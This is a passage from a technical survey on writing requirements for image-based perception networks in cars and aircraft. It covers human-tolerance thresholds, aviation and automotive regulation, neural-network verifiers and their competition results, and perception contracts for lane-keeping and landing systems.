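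Settings such as "brightness plus 30%" affect a dark picture differently from a bright one, so the requirement uses a common scale of visual change:

Δ = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure of how much of an image's quality remains after it is altered. Δ is 0 when the change is invisible or improves the image, and approaches 1 as the image becomes unrecognisable.

About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image, giving 80,000 answers on the main dataset. Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δ and found the point at which people's accuracy dropped by a statistically significant amount.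 That point was Δ = 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and only 0.48 for colour jitter.

The limits are used in two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires the network to be at least as accurate on all images altered up to the limit as it is on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires the network to keep the answer it gave for the original image as often across all changes up to a separately measured limit as it does for barely visible changes. The second requirement needs no labels, so engineers can check it on any images they have.

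None of 13 existing networks met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the failures differ greatly in size. Under random noise, the measured accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. This difference of 0.45 percentage points was smaller than its standard deviation of 0.61 points. ResNet50 failed because the test could not rule out a real drop in accuracy, though it did not establish one. The eight-point loss under altered contrast is much more serious.

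The requirement also has gaps as a specification. It compares a network with itself, so a network that is right a third of the time both before and after the change passes, as an example in the paper shows. It therefore needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy. It also constrains averages, not single images. The limits depend on the size of the experiment. With fewer participants, a real drop in human performance is harder to detect, so the "tolerated" range comes out wider. The limits also do not transfer to other kinds of images. On a dataset with much lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61.

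A more basic objection is that people and networks fail differently. The scale measures how strongly an image has changed for a human viewer, but two changes with the same Δ can have very different effects on a network, and an average over the range can hide the harmful one. A network may also fail on an alteration outside the eight, including one that people would not notice. The requirement also sets no minimum where people fail, although the system may need the network to work there. For example, a landing aid is most useful when the pilot can hardly see the runway. Human performance therefore seems a sensible minimum for conditions where people see well, but a poor substitute for a requirement derived from the system's safety.

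### What regulators ask for

EASA groups its demands under learning assurance, which covers all planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. These actions must also show, with the same confidence, that the component meets its requirements and copes with new and disturbed inputs. An applicant has to define the parameters of the operational design domain, trace them to the conditions of the whole system, set data quality requirements, and verify that the data meet them. Issue 02 covers only networks that stop learning before approval. It describes itself as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance.

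Its successor, Proposed Issue 03, is still a draft, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June with a deadline of 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and of automation that works without a human user present.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second notice was to follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the regulations of particular aviation domains. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the first notice as a proposal.

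Industry is writing the detailed standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through the European standards body EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International. It is a process standard, so it governs how a company develops and assures a learned component, not what a runway detector must output. A draft was open for comment in August and September 2025, and a presentation from that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The standard missed that date. EUROCAE's annual report that June (EUROCAE, 2026) listed it as under development, and in late October the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, showed it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due six months later.

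The delay matters particularly for the operational design domain, because EASA expects "relevant industry standards" to define the domain's parameters, and the delayed standard is the main one in preparation. As of early December 2026, developers of learned aircraft components have guidance and drafts to work from, but no finished standard.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 for AI in series-production road vehicles. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or hardware faults in AI elements, and it focuses on machine learning. The draft's scope included deriving safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, and the evidence for a safety argument. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is more provisional than a full International Standard.

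ISO/PAS 8800 remains in force, but ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards to build on it, ISO/AWI 8800-1 for definitions and ISO/AWI 8800-2 for general requirements. The second is meant to apply to any AI technology, with later parts adding detail for machine learning. According to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a separate report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases has been in preparation since June.

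## Writing properties of an image network's inputs and outputs

Once engineers have stated the conditions a component must handle, they can try to write a requirement for the trained network itself. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, write the familiar pair of input and output conditions as a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. The network N satisfies the property if

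for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y

The input set X is usually defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input value. The output condition Y combines inequalities between outputs, such as "the score for 'stop sign' is at least as high as every other score". Unlike a miss rate, such a property applies to every image in X, so one output that violates Y refutes it. X is the hard part to write because it has to describe a set of images without listing them.

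### Local robustness, and what a verifier does with it

The easiest set to describe is the neighbourhood of one known image. Let x* be that image, c its correct label, and ε the largest permitted change to a pixel. Local robustness then reads:

for every x with |xᵢ − x*ᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, the score for c is at least as high as every other score

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 1/255, a single step of an ordinary digital image.

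A verifier is a program that tries either to prove such a property or to find an input that breaks it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe one common method. The program translates the network into a logical formula, adds the opposite of the property, and looks for a solution. Most of the formula describes ReLU neurons, the commonest building block of image networks. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs a value h:

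if z ≤ 0 then h = 0, and if z > 0 then h = z

A toy network has two input pixels, p and q, and one ReLU neuron with value h = max(0, p − q). Its output is 0.35 − h, and it classifies an image as a stop sign when the output is positive. A known image of a stop sign has p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, which gives an output of 0.25, so the network classifies it correctly. If each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.1, the verifier searches for a p between 0.4 and 0.6 and a q between 0.3 and 0.5 that make the output zero or negative. When p ≤ q, the output is 0.35. When p > q, h is at most 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the output is at least 0.05. This proves that the network classifies all the infinitely many images in the range as stop signs. With ε = 0.2, p = 0.7 and q = 0.2 are allowed and give an output of −0.15. That image is a counterexample, and the engineer can run the network on it to confirm the failure.

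With k neurons there can be 2ᵏ combinations of cases, so verifiers try to avoid checking most of them. They first compute lower and upper limits for each z over all of X. If both limits have the same sign, that neuron has only one case. For the other neurons, they replace the ReLU function with straight lines above and below it. This makes the calculation fast but coarse, so it can fail to prove a property that is true. When that happens, the verifier splits a neuron into its two cases and repeats the calculation for each, a procedure called branch and bound.

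Bauer-Marquart and colleagues look for counterexamples by turning the property into a number that is negative exactly when the network breaks it, then using an optimisation program to lower that number. For local robustness, the number is the score for c minus the highest other score. This often finds counterexamples quickly, but a failed search doesn't prove that the property holds.

### Why robustness is a weak stand-in for correctness

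A robustness proof covers only images close to a known one. It does not extend to a photograph of the same street on another day, which differs by far more than 1/255 in most pixels. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, also define a global version, in which any two images within ε of each other must receive the same label, and call it intractable to verify. It would also be useless over all possible images, because a chain of tiny changes connects any image to any other, so only a network that gives every image the same label could satisfy it.

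A network can also meet a robustness specification while misclassifying images. Xie and colleagues compare the network's classification of the altered image with its classification of the original, so a network that consistently classifies a stop sign as a speed limit passes. Comparing with the correct label c instead rules this out, but it requires labelled images. Developers who use correct labels report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably still classifies correctly after any change within ε. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a network that classifies 83.5% of small photographs correctly, with a certified accuracy of 66.0% for ε = 2/255. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classifies 57.2% correctly, with a certified accuracy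 of 35.5%.

Pixel distance between two images is also a poor measure of the physical difference between the scenes. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. If a white road marking on black asphalt moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edge change by nearly the full brightness range. Raising ε to allow for such changes does not work, because at ε = 0.5 the same uniform grey image is in the neighbourhood of every image. The property would then require the network to report both a pedestrian and an empty road for that grey image.

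### Changes that follow the physics

The alternative is to define X by the physical quantity that varies, so that one number describes a change that affects thousands of pixels. If r(θ) is the image of a scene in which an object has turned by θ, the property becomes "for every θ between 40 and 45 degrees, N(r(θ)) lies in Y".

Estornell and colleagues credit two earlier methods with making this workable for a single rotation, shift or similar change to the whole picture. Semantify-NN feeds θ into the network as an extra input, though the resulting limits are often too loose to be useful. DeepG computes two straight-line limits for each pixel:

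w · θ + b ≤ pixel value ≤ w′ · θ + b′

These limits are tighter than a fixed range for each pixel because they account for all pixels depending on the same θ. With fixed ranges, one pixel could have the value it takes when the object has turned by 40 degrees while its neighbour has the value for 45 degrees.

Objects in real scenes move separately, so Estornell and colleagues divide the picture into objects, each with a mask that marks its pixels. In one example, a simulated arm has two links. The first rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates while being carried by the end of the first. They compute limits for each link with DeepG, then layer the links over the background and derive limits for the finished picture. This took about 26 seconds for colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, compared with 2.3 seconds at 10 by 10. They then use these limits to predict where the controlled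 arm can move, which is part of verifying whole camera loops.

The proof now depends on r accurately describing how the scene looks. A pedestrian who turns around reveals surfaces that do not appear in any rotation of the original picture. Estornell and colleagues also need a scene that divides into known objects, and they tested their method on three simple simulated systems.

The range of movement can also be very small. In one set of 100 properties from the 2026 competition, a camera in an indoor scene moves by about 10⁻⁵ m or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of these properties and refuted six. The car in the braking example moves 0.75 m between two estimates, about 75,000 times as far as the camera.

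### Using a second network to recognise the concept

None of these sets can express "every image that shows a stop sign". Xie and colleagues train a second network g, which they call a specification network, to recognise stop signs. The requirement for the driving network f then becomes:

for every image x, if g(x) = "yes" then f(x) = "decelerate"

This requires no new mathematics, because the verifier can encode both networks in a single formula. Xie and colleagues adapted an existing verifier, Marabou, and tested it on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using images of at most 28 by 28 pixels and networks with at most 105 hidden neurons. One property required the tested network to assign an image to a particular class whenever the specification network did. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in every case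 but one, which timed out.

The engineer must now trust g. If g misses a faded sign, the property places no requirement on f for that image, and if g never answered "yes", every driving network would pass. The traffic-sign result therefore means little without evidence that the specification networks recognise their signs. If g detects a sign where there is none, the verifier reports a violation when f drives on. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, to avoid shared errors. This helps, but both networks can still miss a kind of sign that is rare in all the available data.

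"Every image" also includes meaningless noise. When Xie and colleagues checked an ordinary property of a digit network, the counterexamples they examined did not look like digits. They then added an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce typical images, and applied the property only to images that it reproduced with a small error. The new counterexamples were recognisable digits, which are more useful for debugging. However, the autoencoder now determines which images count as realistic, so the proof does not cover real scenes that it reproduces badly.

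### Letting a simulator supply the truth

A driving simulator does not have to recognise a pedestrian, because it placed the pedestrian in the scene. Girard-Satabin and colleagues build their framework, CAMUS, on this fact. Let s be the simulator's settings, including the number and position of pedestrians, and g(s) the image it produces. The requirement is

for every setting s, the output f(g(s)) is acceptable for s

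Acceptable can mean that the car avoids every pedestrian listed in s, or that a perception module recovers their positions to within a tolerance.

To prove this, the verifier needs the simulator as a formula too. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call producing that formula a key problem for later work, and their example avoids it. Their simulator is a short script that draws white dots on a black square, and the network must report "change direction" exactly when a dot lies in the bottom half. A formula over pixels can express this condition directly, so the example does not test the idea on a problem that needs a simulator. The abstract reports a successful verification, but the paper leaves all experimental results to a later version.

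Even with a complete proof, the engineer would have to trust that the simulator's pictures resemble what the camera sees and that its settings cover the situations that matter. "Pedestrian" would mean whatever the simulator draws as one. If the simulator has no figure for a person pushing a bicycle, the proof would not cover that case. The simulator's advantage over a specification network is that its labels are always correct for the simulated scene, so only realism and coverage remain in doubt.

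### Reading the concept from the network's own features

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, worked on a network from the carmaker Audi that turns a camera image into the next point and direction for the car to follow. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Their method uses the values that the network computes in one of its last layers:

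1. People label images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. The engineers train a small classifier, the characteriser, to reproduce these labels from the layer's values.
3. They record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer over the training images, and sometimes the range of differences between neighbouring neurons.
4. The verifier searches these ranges for values at which the characteriser reports a right bend and the network steers far left.
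5. In operation, a runtime monitor warns when a value leaves its recorded range.

The verifier analyses only the last few layers, which makes the method feasible for a network far too large to analyse in full. Cheng and colleagues proved the property about steering far left, provided the monitor gives no warning. They could not prove that the network never outputs a straight-ahead course on a right bend, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. The characteriser for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They explain that a network tends to discard information its output doesn't depend on, so its last layers may contain no trace of the concept.

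The proof assumes that the characteriser is right about every possible image, including those nobody labelled. The monitor does not check this assumption, because a misjudged bend can produce values well within the recorded ranges. Cheng and colleagues therefore offer a weaker, statistical guarantee. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network also behaves safely on the training images the characteriser gets wrong.

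That figure can mislead when the condition is rare. Suppose 1% of images show a strong right bend and the characteriser misses half of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%, but the proof covers only half of the strong right bends. A contract should therefore state the miss rate among images that show the condition.

### Properties that extend over several frames

All the properties so far judge one image at a time, but some faults appear only in a sequence. A tracked cyclist who disappears for one frame and returns in the next is an obvious error, even if nobody has labelled the video. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Perception logics, such as the one in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, also refer to individual objects and their positions. A simple requirement of this kind is

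□ ∀i ((confidence(i) > 0.8 ∧ inside(i)) → ○ present(i))

The sign □ means "in every frame", ∀i means "for every tracked object i", and ○ means "in the next frame". In words, whenever the module reports an object with confidence above 0.8 and the object is well inside the picture, the module must report the same object in the next frame.

To write the formula, the engineer must settle details that the phrase "objects must not vanish" leaves open. A cyclist who passes behind a lorry would violate this version, so it needs an exception for hidden objects. Replacing "in the next frame" with "within the next three frames" would tolerate a short gap, which makes sense if the braking calculation allows one. The formula also relies on the tracker to match detections of the same object across frames. If the tracker gives the cyclist a new number in each frame, the module violates the formula even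 though it detected the cyclist every time.

This formula checks only that a module's reports are consistent. A module can therefore satisfy it by never reporting anything, or by repeatedly reporting an object that does not exist, like the false detection that Kaul and colleagues recorded for 19 seconds. Checking the formula on recorded drives can reveal a violation but cannot prove that none will occur. A proof would have to treat several frames as inputs to several copies of the network. Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verifiers, could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0 removes this limit.

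### What verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on 3,618 problems for the 2026 competition. Most groups of problems had a limit of six hours of computing time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table below gives the result of the tool that settled the most problems in each listed group.

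| Network | Parameters | Change to the image | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | one pixel up to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | small change to every pixel | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small change to every pixel | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 units of brightness per pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

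The number of ReLU neurons that can be either active or inactive for inputs in X evidently limits verification more than the size of the network does, and a narrow X can keep that number small even in a very large network. Most of the traffic-sign problems could not be proved because counterexamples exist, which show that those networks are not robust. For a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels, the winning verifier proved in 66 of 72 cases that the detector would still locate the object with at least one box.

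These shares do not predict how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own network, because the organisers of several groups removed easy problems. Before choosing the problems for one such group, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% timed out.

A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN in one case, gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using mostly the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, came second without such an error. ACT's result on vision transformers, a newer network design, needs particular caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool managed 123. The designers of this group of problems had removed most of those with counterexamples, so a false "proved" would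 probably go unnoticed, and ACT made ten errors on other problems. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds its results, so an output very close to the limit can fall on the wrong side. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

Verification also has a theoretical limit, because finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe are hard. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) cites a proof that this holds even for the simplest networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving an upper limit on the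 output is correspondingly hard (coNP-hard) for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Some stronger lower bounds rest on an assumption that was refuted in October 2026. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) considers the problem of deciding whether any input can make a network's output positive. For a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and a description of length N, known methods take time roughly N to the power (ℓ − 1) · d. The paper showed that no method could make this exponent grow more slowly than (ℓ + d)² if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, meaning that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis found by its AI. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that it came with a machine-checked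 proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Whether a verification method can beat the bound on the exponent is therefore an open question again, and the refutation does not supply one. The NP-completeness result does not depend on the hypothesis and still stands.

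## Bounding the error a perception module may make

A perception contract limits which estimates a perception module may return in each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived the permitted estimates for their taxiing aircraft from the controller and the vehicle alone. The methods below also use a particular module's outputs, so they can show in which states and conditions that module is good enough.

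### Two conditions on one map

Let h(x, e) be the estimate that the camera and network produce when the true state is x and the conditions, such as lighting and weather, are e. The controller g turns an estimate into a command, and the vehicle model f turns a state and a command into the next state. A perception contract is a map M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call conformance and correctness. For a set I of safe states, they read:

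Conformance: for every x in I and every stated condition e, h(x, e) lies in M(x)

Correctness: for every x in I and every estimate ŷ in M(x), f(x, g(ŷ)) lies in I

If the car starts in I, conformance puts the first estimate in M(x), and correctness then puts the next state in I. The same argument applies to every later step, so if f describes the vehicle correctly, the real system never leaves I, which is therefore an invariant set.

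A map that permits more estimates is easier for a module to conform to, but it makes safety harder to prove. Every module conforms to a map that permits all estimates, but that map is useless for proving safety. If the map permits only the true state, the system is as safe as it would be with perfect perception, but no real module conforms to that map. The engineer needs a map between these extremes that meets both conditions, and for a poor module there may not be one.

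### A lane-keeping example

A car must stay within 1 m of the centre of its lane. Let x be its true offset in metres, positive to the right, and ŷ the estimated offset. At each step the controller removes half of the estimated offset:

x′ = x − ŷ / 2

The next offset x′ stays between −1 and 1 exactly when ŷ lies between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. That range is the loosest safe contract, because any estimate outside it takes the car out of bounds at the next step.

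At the centre, the range runs from −2 to 2, so the estimate may be wrong by up to 2 m either way. When the car is 1 m to the right, the range runs from 0 to 4, so the estimate may understate the offset by up to 1 m or overstate it by up to 3 m. Understating the offset further gives the estimate the wrong sign, and the car steers outwards. Overstating it makes the car correct too strongly, but the car has 2 m of permitted space on that side. A single limit for all states would have to be 1 m in both directions, which would reject many harmless errors near the centre.

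The loosest contract also permits alarming driving. If the car is 1 m to the right and the estimate is 4 m, it moves to 1 m left of the centre. An estimate of −4 m then sends it back. The car can swing from edge to edge forever without the module breaching its contract. An engineer might therefore require that the car never moves further from the centre, or that it may do so only while it stays within 0.2 m of the centre. The permitted estimates, in metres, are then:

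| True offset | Stay within 1 m | Never move further from the centre | Never move further out, except within 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2 to 2 | exactly 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 m | −1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 m | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

No camera system can meet the middle requirement at the centre, although that is where the car is safest.

### Starting from safety and measuring the fit

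Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, ran into this problem with a simulated electric vehicle. It finds its lane with LaneNet, an existing lane-detection network, which supplies an estimated offset and heading. They built the map as follows:

1. Divide the true offsets, up to 1.2 m on either side, and the true headings, up to 15 degrees, into cells.
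2. In each cell, fit a linear function that gives the module's average estimate for each true state. This captures any systematic bias.
3. Around that average, draw the largest ball of estimates that contains no harmful one. An optimisation program computes its radius from the equations of the controller and the vehicle.

The map is correct by construction. As a further check, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the network in the controller's C code with the map and verified the combination with a program analyser. This check is useful because code can differ from the equations it implements, for instance in how it avoids dividing by zero.

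Conformance remained to be measured. They took at least 300 test images per cell, from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, and counted how many estimates fell inside the ball. If p̂ is the measured share among n independent images, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For 300 images and 90% confidence, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

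In the finest division, with 160 cells, several cells had conformance rates above 90%. Rates were very low around the lane centre because the requirement was that the combined error in offset and heading never grows. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that this error stay below a fixed limit, the low rates at the centre disappeared. Rates stayed low in cells where the car is near the edge of the tested range and points further outwards, which is a real danger. A low conformance rate can therefore reflect either the module or an unnecessarily strict requirement.

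Finer cells gave better conformance, but their number multiplies with every additional state variable. The same pattern appeared for a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the measured share as the probability that the system is safe. They sampled states and conditions evenly, whereas a real car spends most of its time in a few of them. (How to turn error frequencies into a contract is a separate problem.)

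### Letting the data decide the shape

When the set of permitted estimates is lopsided around the correct one, a ball can leave out many of them. In the lane example, the permitted estimates at 1 m run from 0 to 4, but the largest ball around the correct estimate of 1 within this range covers only 0 to 2. Astorga and colleagues therefore express contracts as decision trees, which combine simple inequalities between the true state and the estimate.

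The method starts with pairs of true state and estimate collected in simulation, 24,144 for the lane-keeping vehicle and 7,733 for a farm robot. A solver labels a pair harmless if the controller's response to the estimate preserves the invariant, and harmful otherwise. A learning program then proposes a decision tree that separates the harmless pairs from the harmful ones. The solver searches all pairs the tree classifies as harmless, including pairs that no image has produced, for one that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, it adds that pair to the harmful examples and the learning program proposes a new tree.

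For speeds between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, this search found a contract in all 40 regions of the vehicle's state space, using the more tolerant kind of requirement, which lets the error grow while it is small. For a fixed speed of 2.8 m/s, which ought to be easier, the same search failed in seven regions, so failure to find a contract does not mean that none exists. For the farm robot, the search succeeded in all 25 regions.

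The resulting rules are hard to anticipate. One contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre and pointing back towards it. If the offset error in metres plus the heading error in radians is below 0.163, the heading error may not exceed 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees) in one direction, and the rule sets no limit in the other. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

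In regions where some training images had led to harmful estimates, the trees covered all of the harmless estimates, while the balls covered 51% on average. A tree took about 95 seconds per region to compute, and a ball took about 5. On new data from 800 simulated drives, the contracts classified 99.89% of pairs correctly in the easy regions and 88.57% in the regions with harmful estimates, where correct classification matters most.

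Such a contract can detect a perception error even when the error does no harm at the time. In one case, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes, but LaneNet detected only two and placed the car in the left one, so the car did not steer back to the right. This did no harm at low speed, and a check on the car's position would have found nothing wrong. The estimate still violated the contract because the same error breaks the invariant at higher speed.

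The correctness proofs have a small gap. The solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns only false counterexamples. In those cases Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract as safe, although they acknowledge that this is technically not a proof.

### Searching for the conditions in which a contract exists

In some conditions the module is so inaccurate that no contract can satisfy both requirements. Li and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for the conditions in which one exists. It works in the opposite direction from that of Hsieh and colleagues, because it fixes the conformance rate first and then checks safety:

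1. Sample states and conditions, and run the module on the resulting images. Fit a function to the average estimate, then choose a radius, which may vary with the state, that takes in a set share of the estimates.
2. Compute the reachable set of the system with this contract in place of the module.
3. If the reachable set always stays within the requirement, accept the contract and its conditions.
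4. If at some moment the whole reachable set lies outside the requirement, report these starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
5. If only part of it lies outside, split the starting states in two, remove conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and learn a new contract.

The algorithm keeps one ordinary condition throughout, such as normal daylight, and narrows the rest towards it. Li and colleagues prove that it eventually stops if the contract tightens around the module's actual output as the conditions narrow, and if the system does not pass or fail by an infinitely small margin.

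They applied it to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 120 m above the ground and following a 3-degree slope. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The requirement is that the aircraft fly through a sequence of shrinking boxes. The conditions are the ambient light's brightness and the sun's angle. The algorithm used 40,000 samples and 12 rounds of refinement to find a set of conditions with a correct contract and a measured conformance of 92.4%.

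The set has an irregular shape. In nearly normal light with the sun 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction, glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. In dim light with the sun at the same angle, the module works well because the sun supplies the missing brightness. An operational design domain with one range for brightness and another for sun angle would therefore have to exclude good conditions or include bad ones.

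Simulated flights support the boundary between accepted and removed conditions. All 30 landings under accepted conditions met the requirement, while eight of ten under removed conditions broke it. The algorithm reported a counterexample for a second set of starting positions, with heights from 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m. All 30 simulated flights from the states and conditions in that counterexample failed.

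The second system was a racing drone that flew through gates in fog and varying light, in a photorealistic simulation of the researchers' laboratory. Its perception was so sensitive that the researchers aimed for only 70% conformance and measured 72.4%. All 20 test flights under the accepted conditions succeeded, compared with one of 20 outside them. Li and colleagues describe the accepted conditions as proved safe, but that seems too strong because more than a quarter of the sampled estimates fell outside the contract on which the proof depends.

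### What an exceptional image does to the proof

The theorem behind all these methods requires every estimate in a run to lie within the contract. In the 30 successful landings, the module produced about 30,000 estimates, and 410 of them fell outside it, or about 14 per landing. If breaches occurred independently, only about one in a million landings with 1,000 estimates each would have none. Even if 99.99% of estimates met the contract, about one landing in ten would have at least one breach. Real breaches tend to cluster, so more landings would be free of them than this calculation suggests, but the theorem covers only those landings.

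The evidence that the aircraft lands safely therefore comes mainly from the test flights. All 30 succeeded, which shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%. In one of them, the aircraft left the reachable set computed in the proof but still met the requirement.

Most breaches do no harm because a contract that Li and colleagues fit to data is usually much narrower than the loosest safe one. Whether a breach does harm also depends on the car's position. In the lane example, a car 0.2 m from the centre stays in its lane unless the estimate is wrong by more than 1.8 m. A car 1 m from the centre has no such margin on one side. A single estimate of −0.5 m puts it 1.25 m off the centre, however well the module performed on earlier images.

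The conformance rate also has two limitations. The formula for p applies to images that played no part in fitting the contract, but the algorithm of Li and colleagues fits the contract and counts the conforming estimates on the same samples. With 40,000 samples and a simple function, the effect is probably small, and the test flights gave a higher rate of 98.6%. The more serious limitation, which Li and colleagues state, is that the rate may not hold after a distribution shift.

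Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a perception module meets its contract, but they argue that having a contract makes testing far more informative. Engineers can check the contract against images from the field and artificial images of rare situations. They can also drive the car in places with extra sensors that measure its true position, and compare every estimate with the contract. Programs can also search for an image that makes the module violate the contract.

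This is a good reply with respect to testing. A tester who has only the system requirement must wait for the car to leave its lane, whereas the contract can reveal a dangerous estimate on a drive where nothing went wrong. But the reply does not close the gap in the proof, so a safety argument should report the conformance rate next to the theorem.

### Contracts for returning to course

The car in the example can stay inside an invariant set and still swing between the edges of its lane. To rule that out, the engineer can require stability, meaning that the system approaches a target and stays near it. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that measures, in some sense, its distance from the target. If V keeps falling by a sufficient amount whenever the system is outside the target, the system must eventually reach the target.

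For the car, V can be the distance from the centre, and the target can be the strip within 0.2 m of it. Suppose the contract permits only estimates that bring the car at least 5 cm closer to the centre at each step while it is outside the strip, and only estimates that keep it in the strip once it is there. At an offset of 1 m, the permitted estimates range from 0.1 to 3.9 m. A car that starts at the edge then reaches the strip within 16 steps and stays there.

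Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, define such contracts for systems that move continuously. Conformance is unchanged, but correctness now requires that, outside the target, every permitted estimate makes V fall at a rate of at least W(x) > 0. They start from the Lyapunov function of a controller designed for perfect perception and look for conditions in which it still works. Their algorithm learns a contract from samples and divides the states into small cells. It then checks that V falls in each cell using CROWN, which bounds a function's output over a range of inputs. If the check fails, the algorithm narrows the conditions and starts again.

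This method was applied to a landing aircraft whose position should end up within 3.6 m of its reference path. One dataset came from a simulator with varying light and sun angle. The other used Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with added changes in light and snow. For both datasets, the algorithm found conditions in which the aircraft is stable under the contract, and these conditions again formed irregularly shaped regions.

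The check covers only a chosen region of states, because further out the module's errors can become too large for the Lyapunov function V to fall. Engineers therefore also have to show that the aircraft stays in that region. Within it, a Lyapunov contract suits an imperfect module better than an invariant alone, because V may rise after a single bad estimate but falls again once the estimates satisfy the contract. A long series of bad estimates can still carry the aircraft out of the region.

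### Using a contract without knowing the true state

In operation, where the true state is unknown, the system can read the map backwards. For an estimate ŷ, the preimage

M⁻¹(ŷ) = all states x for which ŷ lies in M(x)

contains every true state that could have produced the estimate. If the module conforms, the actual state is among them.

An estimate is more informative when the contract bounds the module's error more tightly. Under the loosest contract of the lane example, an estimate of 0 is possible at every offset from −1 to 1 m, so it gives no information. If tests showed that the module is never wrong by more than 0.3 m, an estimate of 0.5 m would place the car between 0.2 and 0.8 m. Engineers therefore learn inverse contracts directly from the module's measured errors.

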